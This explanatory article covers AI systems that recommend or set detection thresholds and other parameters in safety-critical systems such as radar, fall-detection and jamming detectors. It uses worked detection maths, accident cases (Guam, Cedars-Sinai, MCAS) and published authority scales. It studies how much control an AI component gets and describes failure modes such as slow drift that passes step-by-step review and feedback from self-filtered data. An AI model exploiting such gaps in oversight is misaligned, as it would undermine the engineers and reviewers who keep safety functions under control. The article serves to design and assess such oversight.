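# Keeping AI Advice Separate from Control of Safety-Critical Signal-Processing Parameters

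## Signal-processing parameters and why AI is used to set them

A processing parameter is a value that sets how a system treats a signal, such as a detection threshold, a filter bandwidth or an averaging time. Radars, implanted heart devices and vibration monitors on industrial machines depend on such values. Traditionally, engineers either chose them when commissioning the equipment or wrote simple rules for the equipment to adjust them. Machine-learning components can now recommend new values while the system runs, and in some designs they also apply those values without a person's approval. Keeping AI advice separate from control means that the AI recommends values, and a person or conventional verified software decides whether to apply them.

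The separation matters most where the signal feeds a safety function, meaning one that must work to keep people from harm, such as detecting an aircraft or a dangerous heart rhythm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. A parameter change can raise risk above that level even when every component works as designed. For example, a radar can miss an aircraft because its detection threshold is set too high.

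### From sensor to alarm

The stages between raw signal and alarm come in much the same order in any device. Kurtoğlu and Rahman (2025), in *Direction of Arrival estimation with Virtual Antenna Array*, simulated the first half of this sequence for a car radar. The radar transmits a tone that rises steadily in frequency, and a mixer combines the returning echo with the tone being transmitted at that moment. The further away the target, the more the two differ in frequency. A band-pass filter then discards frequencies outside the band of interest. The filter's upper cut-off is a parameter that limits the radar's range, because distant targets produce high difference frequencies. Two Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, sort what remains into a grid of cells, each holding the power received from one distance at one speed. The detector compares each cell with a threshold.

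A tracker joins detections from successive looks into tracks, each the path of a single object, and drops detections that fit no track. The last stage decides whether a track warrants an alarm. An implanted defibrillator works similarly, but on a voltage instead of a grid. It filters the heart's signal, marks a beat when the voltage crosses a threshold, and acts once it has counted enough fast beats.

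| Stage | What it does | Typical parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Turns an echo, heartbeat or vibration into an electrical signal | Gain, sampling rate |
| Filter | Removes frequencies that carry nothing useful | Cut-off frequencies, averaging time |
| Detector | Decides whether there is more than noise | Threshold, number of neighbouring cells used to estimate the noise |
| Tracker | Links detections over time | Detections needed to start a track, misses allowed before dropping it |
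| Alarm | Decides when to warn or act | Required persistence, boundaries of the protected zone |

These parameters interact. A low detector threshold lets through a lot of noise, which a strict tracker may then remove, so an engineer who looks at one parameter alone can easily misjudge its effect.

Manufacturers expect their customers to change some of these parameters. Navtech Radar's manual page *Tracker Settings (Radar Settings)* covers a threshold and the width of the window over which the radar averages noise, both of which can be adjusted for each site. The page includes a warning that a lower threshold detects more but can also raise more false alarms. An operator can edit the settings of several radars at once. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) report on processing for the ASR-9, an airport surveillance radar, has a chapter on "variable site parameters".

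### Processing, proposing and setting

AI can enter this chain in three ways. The first is to process the signal itself, typically with a neural network that replaces the detector. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), a network did worse than a conventional detector when trained on a basic data set, but clearly better when trained on a richer one. False alarms have been the harder problem. Conventional detectors usually hold their false-alarm rate steady as conditions change, but learned ones did not, so *CFARnet* (2022) builds that requirement into training. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a network's confidence tends to overstate its performance once the clutter (unwanted echoes from ground, sea or rain) differs from the training data.

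Alternatively, the AI acts as an adviser, leaving the conventional chain in place and proposing values for its parameters. The telecom-network design in *From Intents to Actions* (2026) gives its advisory layer a more limited role. The layer chooses only the direction of a change, not its size, and must cite measured figures in its justification.

In the third arrangement, the AI sets the parameters and so has authority, meaning it can make a parameter value take effect in the running system. In *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar*, Ahmad, Zaman and colleagues (2026) gave a language model this role over a simulated radar. The model takes a command in ordinary English, chooses a processing method, fills in the method's parameters and runs it. It met every criterion in 86.1% of 180 trials. In three trials, the command specified sidelobes (the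 antenna's response in unwanted directions) of −30 dB, but the model entered +30 and the software could not compute a result. In eight others, its output included the condition that a method requires, but it ran the method even though the condition did not hold.

Advice can be separated from control when AI proposes or sets parameters for a conventional processing chain, because the AI passes the chain a distinct value that a person or another system can reject before it is used. A network that does the detection itself has no such hand-over point, because its decision rule is spread across its weights. The same trained model can either advise or control, depending on whether its output goes to a reviewer or directly into the detector's memory, and there are several levels of authority between those two.

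### A radar with numbers

A surveillance radar that watches for aircraft must determine whether the power in each cell comes from an echo or from noise. Because the noise varies with place and time, the detector estimates it separately for each cell. It averages the power in N neighbouring cells, skipping a few guard cells next to the tested one so that a large target does not leak into the average. It then multiplies the average by a factor a and reports a target if the power in the tested cell exceeds the result. Engineers call this a cell-averaging constant-false-alarm-rate (CA-CFAR) detector. Detectors of this family date from the 1960s.

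Two probabilities describe a radar's detection performance. The false-alarm probability, Pfa, is the chance that noise alone triggers a detection in one tested cell. The detection probability, Pd, is the chance that the radar detects a real target of a given strength in one look.

Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, gives formulas for both, on the assumption that noise power follows an exponential distribution and that the cells are independent. The reasoning is short. Noise with mean power m exceeds a fixed threshold T with probability e^(−T/m). In the CA-CFAR detector T is itself random, since it equals a/N times the sum of the N neighbours, so one averages e^(−T/m) over their possible values. Each neighbour contributes a factor 1/(1 + a/N), and together they give

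Pfa = (1 + a/N)^(−N).

The noise power m has dropped out. If all the noise doubles, the threshold doubles with it and the false-alarm probability stays where it was. Solving for the factor gives

a = N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1).

A target raises the mean power in the tested cell from m to m(1 + S), where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. For a Swerling 1 target, a standard model in which the echo's power fluctuates randomly from one look to the next, again with an exponential distribution, the same averaging yields

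Pd = (1 + a/(N(1 + S)))^(−N).

The baseline radar uses N = 16 and Pfa = 10^-6, which makes a = 21.9, so the threshold is about 22 times the average noise. A target at 20 dB, a hundred times stronger than the noise, gives Pd = 0.81. At 15 dB, about 32 times the noise, Pd is 0.52, so the radar misses the target on nearly half its looks.

Part of this loss comes from having to estimate the noise. If the noise power were known exactly, a factor of 13.8 would achieve the same Pfa, and Pd would be 0.87 and 0.65 at the two strengths. Averaging over 32 neighbours lowers a to 17.3 and raises Pd to 0.84 and 0.59, but the wider window is more likely to include something other than noise.

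### Why fixed settings fall short

The crudest fixed setting is a threshold in absolute units. Suppose an engineer measures the noise once, sets the threshold at 13.8 times the mean noise power and leaves it there. If the noise power doubles, Pfa rises from 10^-6 to 10^-3. A radar that tests a million cells on each turn of the antenna then goes from one false alarm per turn to a thousand.

CA-CFAR solves this problem as long as the neighbours resemble the tested cell, but often they do not. For example, a tested cell just inland of a shoreline may have half its neighbours in strong land clutter and the other half over water, where the clutter is ten times weaker. The weaker half lowers the average and therefore the threshold. By the averaging argument above, the baseline radar's Pfa rises to about 3.6 × 10^-4, about 360 times the design value. A second aircraft can instead raise the threshold.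 If one of the 16 neighbours contains another fluctuating target at 20 dB, Pd for the first aircraft falls from 0.81 to 0.34. Weinberg's simulations show both effects, with other settings.

Radar engineers have devised many variants in response, and *CT-CFAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys where each fails. One splits the window in two and uses the half with the lower average, which helps when a second target is present but tends to cause false alarms at clutter edges. Using the half with the higher average has the opposite weakness of hiding targets. Another variant sorts the neighbours by power and uses the k-th as its noise estimate, but the best k depends on the number of interfering targets, which is not known beforehand. The choice of method is therefore another setting that suits only some conditions.

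Deliberate jamming makes a fixed threshold even less reliable, including in sophisticated detectors. In *Subspace-based Second-Order Detection Architectures for Radar Signals*, Acito, Orlando and Ricci (2026) designed a 16-channel detector that estimates clutter and jamming separately, and tested one fixed threshold in simulation. They set the threshold for a Pfa of 10^-4 with clutter and jamming both at 30 dB above the noise. Without changing it, they then varied the jamming from 20 to 59 dB and the clutter from 30 to 60 dB. At high jammer power the actual Pfa was off by more than a factor of ten. Clutter power made little difference overall, and mattered mainly where the detector had too few samples to estimate the clutter well. Tests that varied only the clutter would therefore have made the threshold look reliable.

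Their remedy, which used no AI, was a table of the correct thresholds for 14 levels of jamming, each computed from a million simulated trials. In operation, the detector estimates the jammer's power from data collected while its own transmitter is silent, then interpolates between the two nearest entries. This kept Pfa close to 10^-4 over the tested range, including at jammer levels between entries, though errors were somewhat larger when samples were scarce.

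### Classical and learned adaptation

CA-CFAR and the jamming table are both forms of classical adaptation, in which the effective threshold changes with conditions according to a rule that engineers wrote and can analyse. They can derive the false-alarm probability, as with CA-CFAR, or compute it by simulation for every table entry. The rule can still fail, as it does at the shoreline, but engineers can work out where and by how much before the radar goes into service.

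Lookup tables grow exponentially with the number of conditions they cover. Fourteen levels of jamming need 14 entries, adding 14 levels of clutter raises that to 196, and five such conditions would need more than half a million, each with its own simulations. Ahmad and colleagues argue more broadly that fixed rules and lookup tables are reliable in well-specified situations but generalise poorly beyond them. Their evidence is narrower than that claim. The rule-based controller they compared with their language model succeeded in 15% of trials, but it matched keywords, so the result mostly reflects how badly keyword matching handles rephrased commands.

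Learned adaptation replaces the written rule with a policy trained on data, usually a neural network that takes recent measurements and outputs a parameter value. In *Learning Adaptive Parameter Policies for Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering*, Straka, Giraldo-Grueso and Zanetti (2026) applied it to the estimation filters that trackers rely on. The filter's equations stay fixed, and a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) selects a numerical setting at each step. They argue for learning because an error made now carries over into later estimates, so the best setting for the current step, which is all that conventional tuning accounts for, may not be the best for the whole track. In their experiments, the learned policies improved both the accuracy of the estimates and the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty.

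An engineer who uses a network gives up the formula, because no equation like the one for Pfa relates the network's weights to a false-alarm rate. The engineer therefore has to learn the network's behaviour mainly from tests, and the findings hold for conditions like those in the tests.

In *CORA*, Gopal and Rouil (2026) measure how much learning helps in setting a detector's parameters. Their detector watches a 5G mobile network for jamming and has three parameters: sensitivity, persistence (how many detections in a row raise an alarm) and grace (how many quiet samples an alarm can last through). These allow 175 combinations. Every five samples, a small neural network may move one parameter by one step. Nobody has correct answers for a new site, so the training reward came from a second detector that examined old recordings with hindsight, and a miss was penalized 1.5 times as heavily as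 a false alarm. Gopal and Rouil then froze the neural network and tested it on recordings from a configuration it had not trained on. They repeated this for ten configurations and for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN.

| Detector settings | Share of jamming samples caught | False alarms per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | 0.687 | 1.98 |
| Best fixed setting on past recordings | 0.784 | 33.26 |
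| Learned, PPO | 0.771 | 24.93 |
| Learned, DQN | 0.738 | 13.11 |

The learned controllers catch more jamming than the default but raise more false alarms, so whether they are worth using depends on the application. The default is the right choice for an operator who can tolerate only five false alarms per 1,000 samples, because it met that limit in nine of the ten configurations, while DQN met it in one and PPO in none. Gopal and Rouil also compared the detectors on a combined score, chosen in advance, that favours catching jamming. PPO scored highest among the detectors that can run live, but its lead over the default and over the best fixed setting was not statistically significant.

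The second row of the table bears on whether an adviser needs authority. A single setting, chosen once from old recordings, caught slightly more jamming than either controller that adjusted itself live. Live control mainly reduced false alarms, and only DQN's 61% reduction was statistically significant. A person can also review a fixed setting before it takes effect.

Training data also limited performance. When Gopal and Rouil trained the controllers only on jammers with constant power and tested them on jammers with varying power, both had lower combined scores (0.747 and 0.735) than the fixed default (0.782).

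## How an unreviewed parameter change causes harm

A parameter change can make a system more dangerous even though every component works and the operator's display looks better. Suppose controllers using the baseline radar complain about false alarms, and an adviser recommends cutting the false-alarm probability, Pfa, from 10^-6 to 10^-8. This raises the threshold from 21.9 to 34.6 times the average noise, an increase of 2 dB. At a million cells per turn, controllers see one false alarm every hundred turns instead of one every turn.

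The cost is a lower detection probability, Pd, especially for weak targets.

| | Pfa = 10^-6 | Pfa = 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pd at 20 dB | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Pd at 15 dB | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Three successive misses at 20 dB | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Three successive misses at 15 dB | 11% | 26% |

A tracker drops an aircraft after a set number of successive misses. The percentages are based on the assumption that the echo's strength varies independently from one turn to the next. If an echo stays weak for several turns, long runs of misses are more common than the table shows.

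Controllers would notice the benefit of this change long before the harm. At the old setting, the chance of five turns in a row without a false alarm was below 1%, so they would see the improvement almost at once. A missed aircraft, however, leaves nothing on the screen to count. To tell a Pd of 0.71 from one of 0.81 with reasonable confidence, an engineer needs about 150 looks at targets whose presence and strength are known from another source, such as a test flight.

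### Failure modes

Missed detections are one of eight common ways a parameter setting can cause harm. What an operator notices differs a good deal among the eight.

| Failure | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Missed detections | Fewer alarms and a cleaner display |
| Alarm flood | More alarms than anyone can check |
| Masking | One aircraft where there are two |
| Lag | A spell of false alarms or misses after conditions change |
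| Outdated settings | Usually nothing, until a situation arises that the old settings do not suit |
| Coupled parameters | Trouble in a part of the system that nobody changed |
| Slow drift | No visible effect from any single change |
| Feedback | Performance figures that keep improving |

**Alarm floods** can occur when even a small false-alarm probability applies to a large number of tests. Relaxing Pfa from 10^-6 to 10^-5 raises the baseline radar's Pd at 20 dB only from 0.81 to 0.85, but gives its controllers ten false alarms per turn. People who get alarms at that rate tend to ignore them or switch them off, so a setting meant to improve detection can reduce the number of aircraft protected.

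Raising the threshold makes one aircraft more likely to mask another. With a second aircraft of equal strength in the window, the adviser's cut to 10^-8 lowers Pd at 20 dB from 0.34 to 0.23. An engineer who tests the new setting with one aircraft at a time will not find this loss, yet controllers need to see both aircraft when two are close together.

Making a noise estimate steadier can also make it **lag** further behind changes in the noise. Consider a detector that averages the noise in a cell over its previous looks instead of over neighbouring cells, with Pfa at 10^-6. In steady conditions, Pd at 20 dB is 0.75 with an average over 10 looks and 0.82 with 20, so an adviser with data only from calm weather will recommend 20. Suppose rain raises the noise tenfold and then stops. Ten looks later, the 10-look average contains no rain and Pd is back at 0.75, but with the 20-look average Pd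 is only 0.35, because half of its looks were taken in rain.

Outdated settings can cause harm even if nobody changes them. In 1997 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rechecked a low-altitude warning system at 193 sites. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a short file from a crash investigation, reports that the FAA found nobody had adapted the settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, to a newly commissioned ASR-9 radar. An AI adviser trained on recordings from the old radar could likewise recommend settings that don't suit the new one.

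**Coupled parameters** are values that are safe only in certain combinations. Suppose an adviser halves the baseline radar's window to 8 cells, so that less of it falls across a shoreline, but leaves the multiplier at 21.9. An average over 8 cells fluctuates more and is more often too low, so Pfa rises from 10^-6 to 2.6 × 10^-5. Keeping Pfa at 10^-6 with 8 cells requires a multiplier of 37. Someone who checked each value only against its own permitted range would miss the problem.

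**Slow drift** gets past any check based only on the size of each step. If an adviser cuts Pfa by 20% at a time, 21 cuts take it from 10^-6 to just below 10^-8. Each cut lowers Pd at 20 dB by less than half a percentage point. A reviewer who compares each proposal only with the current setting, not the original, could reasonably approve all 21.

**Feedback** arises when the adviser learns from data that its own settings have filtered. Suppose half the aircraft in an area return echoes at 20 dB and the other half at 15 dB. Raising the threshold to lower Pfa from 10^-6 to 10^-8 reduces the weaker half's share of detections from 39% to 33%. Aircraft with weak echoes then seem rarer to an adviser that learns from the detection log, so it estimates that a high threshold misses fewer aircraft, which can justify raising the threshold again. Gopal and Rouil's jamming detector had some protection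 against this because its training reward did not depend on its own alarms.

### A threshold tuned on one person

Engineers often have to choose a threshold from very little data. Trinh, Thai and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar*, for a radar meant to detect an elderly person lying on the floor after a fall. This is harder than detecting the fall itself because someone who barely moves returns a weak echo, which reflections from the floor and furniture can mask. They tested the radar in a room furnished like a care home, with seven people each lying at five spots on the floor, viewed from two radar positions. The detector is the same type as the baseline radar's and has a multiplier called k.

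They chose k by trying a range of values on one person's data. Among the values that produced false alarms in no more than 10% of empty-room frames, they kept the one that best balanced hits and misses. They did this separately for each of the two methods they were comparing for finding a direction from the antennas' combined signals. The best k was about 1.4 with the chip vendor's method and 2.4 with their own.

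An engineer who installed the new method but kept k at 1.4 would probably let in more clutter, and one who used 2.4 with the vendor's method would lose weak echoes. Because of this coupling, a software update to the direction-finding stage can require a new threshold even though the detector's own code has not changed.

Trinh and colleagues then held k fixed for everyone. On average, the new method detected the person in the right place in 92% of frames, compared with 82% for the vendor's method. The worst results, for one person at one spot, were 40% and 27%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could raise an alarm when at least 80% of frames over 20 seconds contain a detection. With the new method, 12 of the 70 combinations of person, spot and radar position averaged less than 80%, so an alarm in those cases might come late or not at all.

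The person on whom the threshold was tuned had the lowest average of the seven with both methods, so overfitting to an individual does not explain the poor results. The threshold may have been stricter than necessary. In tests of the empty room across all sessions, false alarms occurred in about 1% of frames with the vendor's method and in none with the new one, while the tuning rule allowed 10%. A lower k might have recovered some of the missed frames, but Trinh and colleagues did not report results for other values across the whole group.

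Letting an adviser retune k in a working care home might not help. Staff can report a false alarm as soon as they respond and find an empty floor, but they learn of a missed fall only if someone happens to find the resident. An adviser that learned from these reports would therefore receive far more evidence for raising k than for lowering it.

### The silenced altitude warning on Guam

Three cases that official investigators examined show what such changes can do in service. None of them involved AI.

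On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into high ground about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's approach radar had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. It gave no alert for flight 801 because the FAA had deliberately switched it off across almost all of its coverage area, according to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

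The parameter set the area in which the warning operated, originally a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. In March 1993, FAA technicians prepared software that suppressed alerts within 54 miles of the radar, to stop nuisance alarms until someone found a better solution. This left only a ring one mile wide, which has less than 4% of the circle's area and is far from the runway at every point.

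The Guam facility requested the change and the FAA's regional office approved it, but investigators found no record of the approval, and the FAA could not give the specific reasons for the change. An FAA order called for a brief written report whenever staff suppressed the warning. The new setting took effect in February 1995 with no expiration date.

Later reviews did not correct the suppression. In July 1995, FAA evaluators noted that the warning was suppressed, but they listed this as information only, which required no action, because the agency had no established policy on the system. The next software version, which entered service in April 1996, contained the same ring. Evaluators visited again in April 1997, four months before the crash, and their report did not mention the suppression.

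The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to cross-check it. The loss of the warning that this parameter suppressed, and the FAA's poor management of the system, contributed but were not the main cause. A separate radar system on Guam still had its visual warning, which appeared about six seconds before impact.

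The FAA restored the full area 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted other parameters to reduce nuisance alarms. Controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, so the original complaint was real, but switching the warning off had not been the only option. The FAA also flew test aircraft at 23 sites. According to the NTSB file, the flights at Florence, South Carolina, revealed another area without warnings that nobody had known about.

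### The CT overdoses at Cedars-Sinai

In February 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles began using new settings on three CT scanners for brain perfusion scans, which show blood flow in patients who may have had a stroke. The manufacturer recommended a voltage of 80 kV and an X-ray tube current of 200 mA. According to the state investigators' report quoted in HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Issues Interim Recommendations on CT Scans* (2009), the new settings were 120 kV and an "automatic" current, which the scanner set itself, usually at around 500 mA.

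The effects of these two changes multiply. Radiation dose rises in proportion to the current and roughly with the square of the voltage, so 2.5 times the current and 1.5 times the voltage give between five and six times the dose. AuntMinnie reported that patients actually received 3 to 4 gray to the head, up to eight times the expected maximum of 0.5 gray.

Diagnostic Imaging reported that the hospital had developed its own scanning protocol to get better data on strokes, and that it attributed the overdoses to a misunderstanding about a default setting built into the scanner. The publication also questioned why an automatic mode normally meant to keep the dose low had raised it. The Food and Drug Administration's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) offers a likely answer. The agency, which regulates medical devices in the US, warned that automatic exposure control relies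 on associated parameters whose default values may not suit a particular scan. If nobody reviews them, the patient can receive too much radiation, or so little that the image is poor.

The FDA found that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals used them according to the manufacturers' specifications. It recommended that any change to a default protocol go through the hospital's quality assurance programme before the protocol is used on patients, with a radiologist and a physicist approving both image quality and dose. It also recommended that operators check the dose on the scanner's display before each scan. Diagnostic Imaging reported that some scanners already had password locks to prevent accidental changes to master protocols, but that hospitals often left them off.

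At Cedars-Sinai the overdoses continued for 18 months and affected 206 patients by the hospital's initial count. They were discovered in August 2009 because a patient complained of hair loss. About 40% of the 206 had hair loss or reddened skin, so most had no obvious sign of injury. A higher dose generally makes a CT image less noisy, so no one would have noticed the overdoses from the images. By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, and it warned that overdoses too small to cause visible injury might go undetected.

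### The enlarged authority of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX case involves a flight-control limit rather than a signal-processing setting, but it shows how an approval can remain in place after the approved value changes. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. Boeing originally limited each movement to 0.6 degrees and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators found the higher limit allowed far more movement than the original safety assessment had specified.

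Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds. Test flights had shown that the aircraft handled less predictably than desired just before a stall, according to a New York Times report cited in AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says two senior managers approved the redesign on March 30, 2016. About three hours later, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

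Boeing did not give the FAA documents about the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which covered an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the same investigation found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the increased range, while the FAA representative who approved the changes said nobody had mentioned them.

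According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, a category that did not require more rigorous analysis. Because of that rating, according to AirlineRatings, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed in a simulator or examine repeated false activations.

Boeing already had some of the relevant evidence. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing repeatedly noted this in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no specific rule required it. In June 2016, after another test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but noted that a pilot fighting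 MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

False data from a single sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its current position (FAA, 2020). As in the drift problem, but within minutes, repeated commands therefore added up to more than the pilots could counter with the elevators, the movable surfaces they use to raise and lower the nose.

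Boeing's corrections addressed each step in that sequence. The revised software compares two sensors, activates at most once each time the nose is too high, and stops moving the stabilizer before the pilots lose the ability to counter it.

According to HSToday, a later inspector general's review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in that process had contributed to the FAA's serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

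### What carries over to AI advice

Each of these changes addressed a real problem, and its benefit appeared sooner and more often than its harm. Data from routine operations have the same imbalance, because they contain many nuisance alarms and hardly any aircraft about to hit a hill. An AI adviser trained on these data may recommend something like the Guam setting, which would score well on them, unless its designers add the rare cases and give them enough weight.

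The cases also show that a sound approval depends on an accurate description of what is being approved. At Cedars-Sinai, choosing "automatic" meant accepting whatever current the scanner selected, under settings that the hospital had misunderstood. Similarly, someone approving an AI component that sets its own parameters has to consider every value the component could choose, together with the other settings in force, not just the values it chose during a demonstration.

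Other features of these cases apply less well to AI advisers. The House committee found that Boeing employees played down MCAS partly to avoid extra certification and training costs. A company deploying an AI adviser may have similar motives, but they would be the company's rather than the adviser's. At Guam, investigators could not establish the specific reasons for a change made only four years before the crash. Such gaps are easier to avoid with an AI adviser, since software can log every proposal and the data behind it.

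These accidents also don't show how often AI advice would be wrong, or whether it would be worse than human judgement. People made all three decisions, and the cases are well known because the consequences were severe. Good AI advice might even have helped at Guam, by finding settings that reduced nuisance alarms without switching off the warning.

The largest difference is speed. The changes at Guam, Cedars-Sinai and Boeing were single decisions that stayed in force for months or years, which left time for a physicist's approval or a test flight. Gopal and Rouil's controller can change a parameter every five samples, and no one can review changes individually at that rate. When a component adjusts settings continuously, people have to decide in advance which combinations of values it may use.

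## Deciding how much authority the AI component gets

Engineers can decide in four steps how much authority an adviser should have. They name the safety function, trace every path from the adviser's output to it, and work out what happens if that output is wrong, late or absent. Then they assign the least authority that delivers the benefit they want. Published scales help with this last step because they define degrees of authority and the requirements for each.

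### The decision procedure

A numerical requirement for a safety function lets engineers test parameter changes against it. "Detecting aircraft" is too vague for that. For the baseline radar, the requirement could be that an aircraft at 20 dB has less than a 1% chance of being missed three times in a row. The current setting meets this requirement at 0.7%, and the setting with a Pfa of 10^-8 fails it at 2.4%. Engineers also need to know how severe a failure would be. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, classes an outcome as catastrophic if it could include death. A missed aircraft belongs in that class because it can lead to a collision.

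The adviser can influence the detector most obviously by writing directly to its memory, or by showing a proposal to an operator who may act on it. Less obviously, it can influence the detector through the alarm list, if it also sorts alarms, and through the recordings that engineers use to test the next setting, if it chooses which ones to keep. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) recommend breaking each safety function down into the software, hardware and human tasks that support it, in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*. Software that serves several functions gets the strictest rating that any of them requires. For example, if one threshold feeds both a traffic display and a low-altitude warning, an adviser that sets it needs the stricter of the two ratings.

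*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) gives a useful checklist for assessing the consequences. A controller can fail to act when it should, act when it should not, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue for too long or stop too soon. Suppose the adviser recommends cutting Pfa to 10^-8 while heavy clutter is causing false alarms. If the new value takes effect only after the clutter has gone, the radar misses more weak echoes for no benefit. If it takes effect on time but nobody reverses it, the radar keeps missing those echoes needlessly after the clutter clears. Losing the adviser does no harm as long as the existing setting remains safe. But operators who have relied on it for years may no longer know how to tune the radar themselves, and then an outage is also a hazard.

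How much authority the adviser needs depends largely on how much time there is to review its proposals. An engineer has weeks to review one when clutter changes with the seasons, but no time when a jammer switches on between two turns of the antenna.

Designers should start by giving the AI component no authority and add only what they need, but anyone classifying a finished design should start by assuming the component has full authority. Tran and colleagues initially treat every safety function as if software controlled it autonomously, and move it to a less demanding category only if the structure of the system justifies that.

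### The published scales

Risk assessments usually combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, *MIL-STD-882E* replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, because engineers can rarely estimate how often a software function will fail. The degree of control and the severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs.

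| Software control category | What the software can do | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anything else to detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 |
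| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 |
| 4, influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 |

"Critical" is the next severity class down and includes permanent partial disability. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, index 3 also omits the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety testing. A programme manager who decides not to fund this work must prepare a formal risk assessment so that the appropriate authority can decide whether to accept the risk, which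 the standard rates as high at index 1. According to Mutuel, the US Army's aviation and missile safety office is adapting its criteria for software control to AI.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, classifies AI by how it is involved with the safety function, which it calls the usage level, and by how well existing standards cover the technology.

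| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Operates in a safety-relevant system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Operates in such a system but cannot make its decisions automatically, as with diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automated decisions |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
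| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour |

An AI technology is Class I if existing functional-safety standards are enough to develop and review it, Class II if engineers need additional methods, and Class III if even those would not be enough. ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to fall into Class II or III. At levels A1 to C, there is no known way to make Class III technology safe enough, and the scheme covers only models that have stopped learning. Neither restriction applies at level D, so developers have a strong incentive to claim that level.

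*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) makes that claim for an AI system that forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship refuels. The paper's reason is that a conventional controller independently shuts down the refuelling if the hydrogen concentration gets too high. However, the forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems a better fit, even though the shutdown is independent.

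ISO/IEC's scale does not consider severity. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational-safety experts André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticised a draft for this, saying it did not consider the actual risk from the whole system. They also objected that its technology classes depended on compliance with standards that barely addressed AI, and not on features of the technology itself. The published version has the same basic structure. Flehmig and colleagues report that a successor, TS 22440, is still in draft.

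The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its scale on what the human user can still do. The second issue of its *Concept Paper* (2024) sets out Levels 1A to 3B, and its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) also lists a Level 0.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct user interaction or any link to decisions | Not applicable |
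| 1A | Helps the user gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically; the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions with relative independence; the user supervises and can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it when an alert shows that safety requires it | Limited |
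| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

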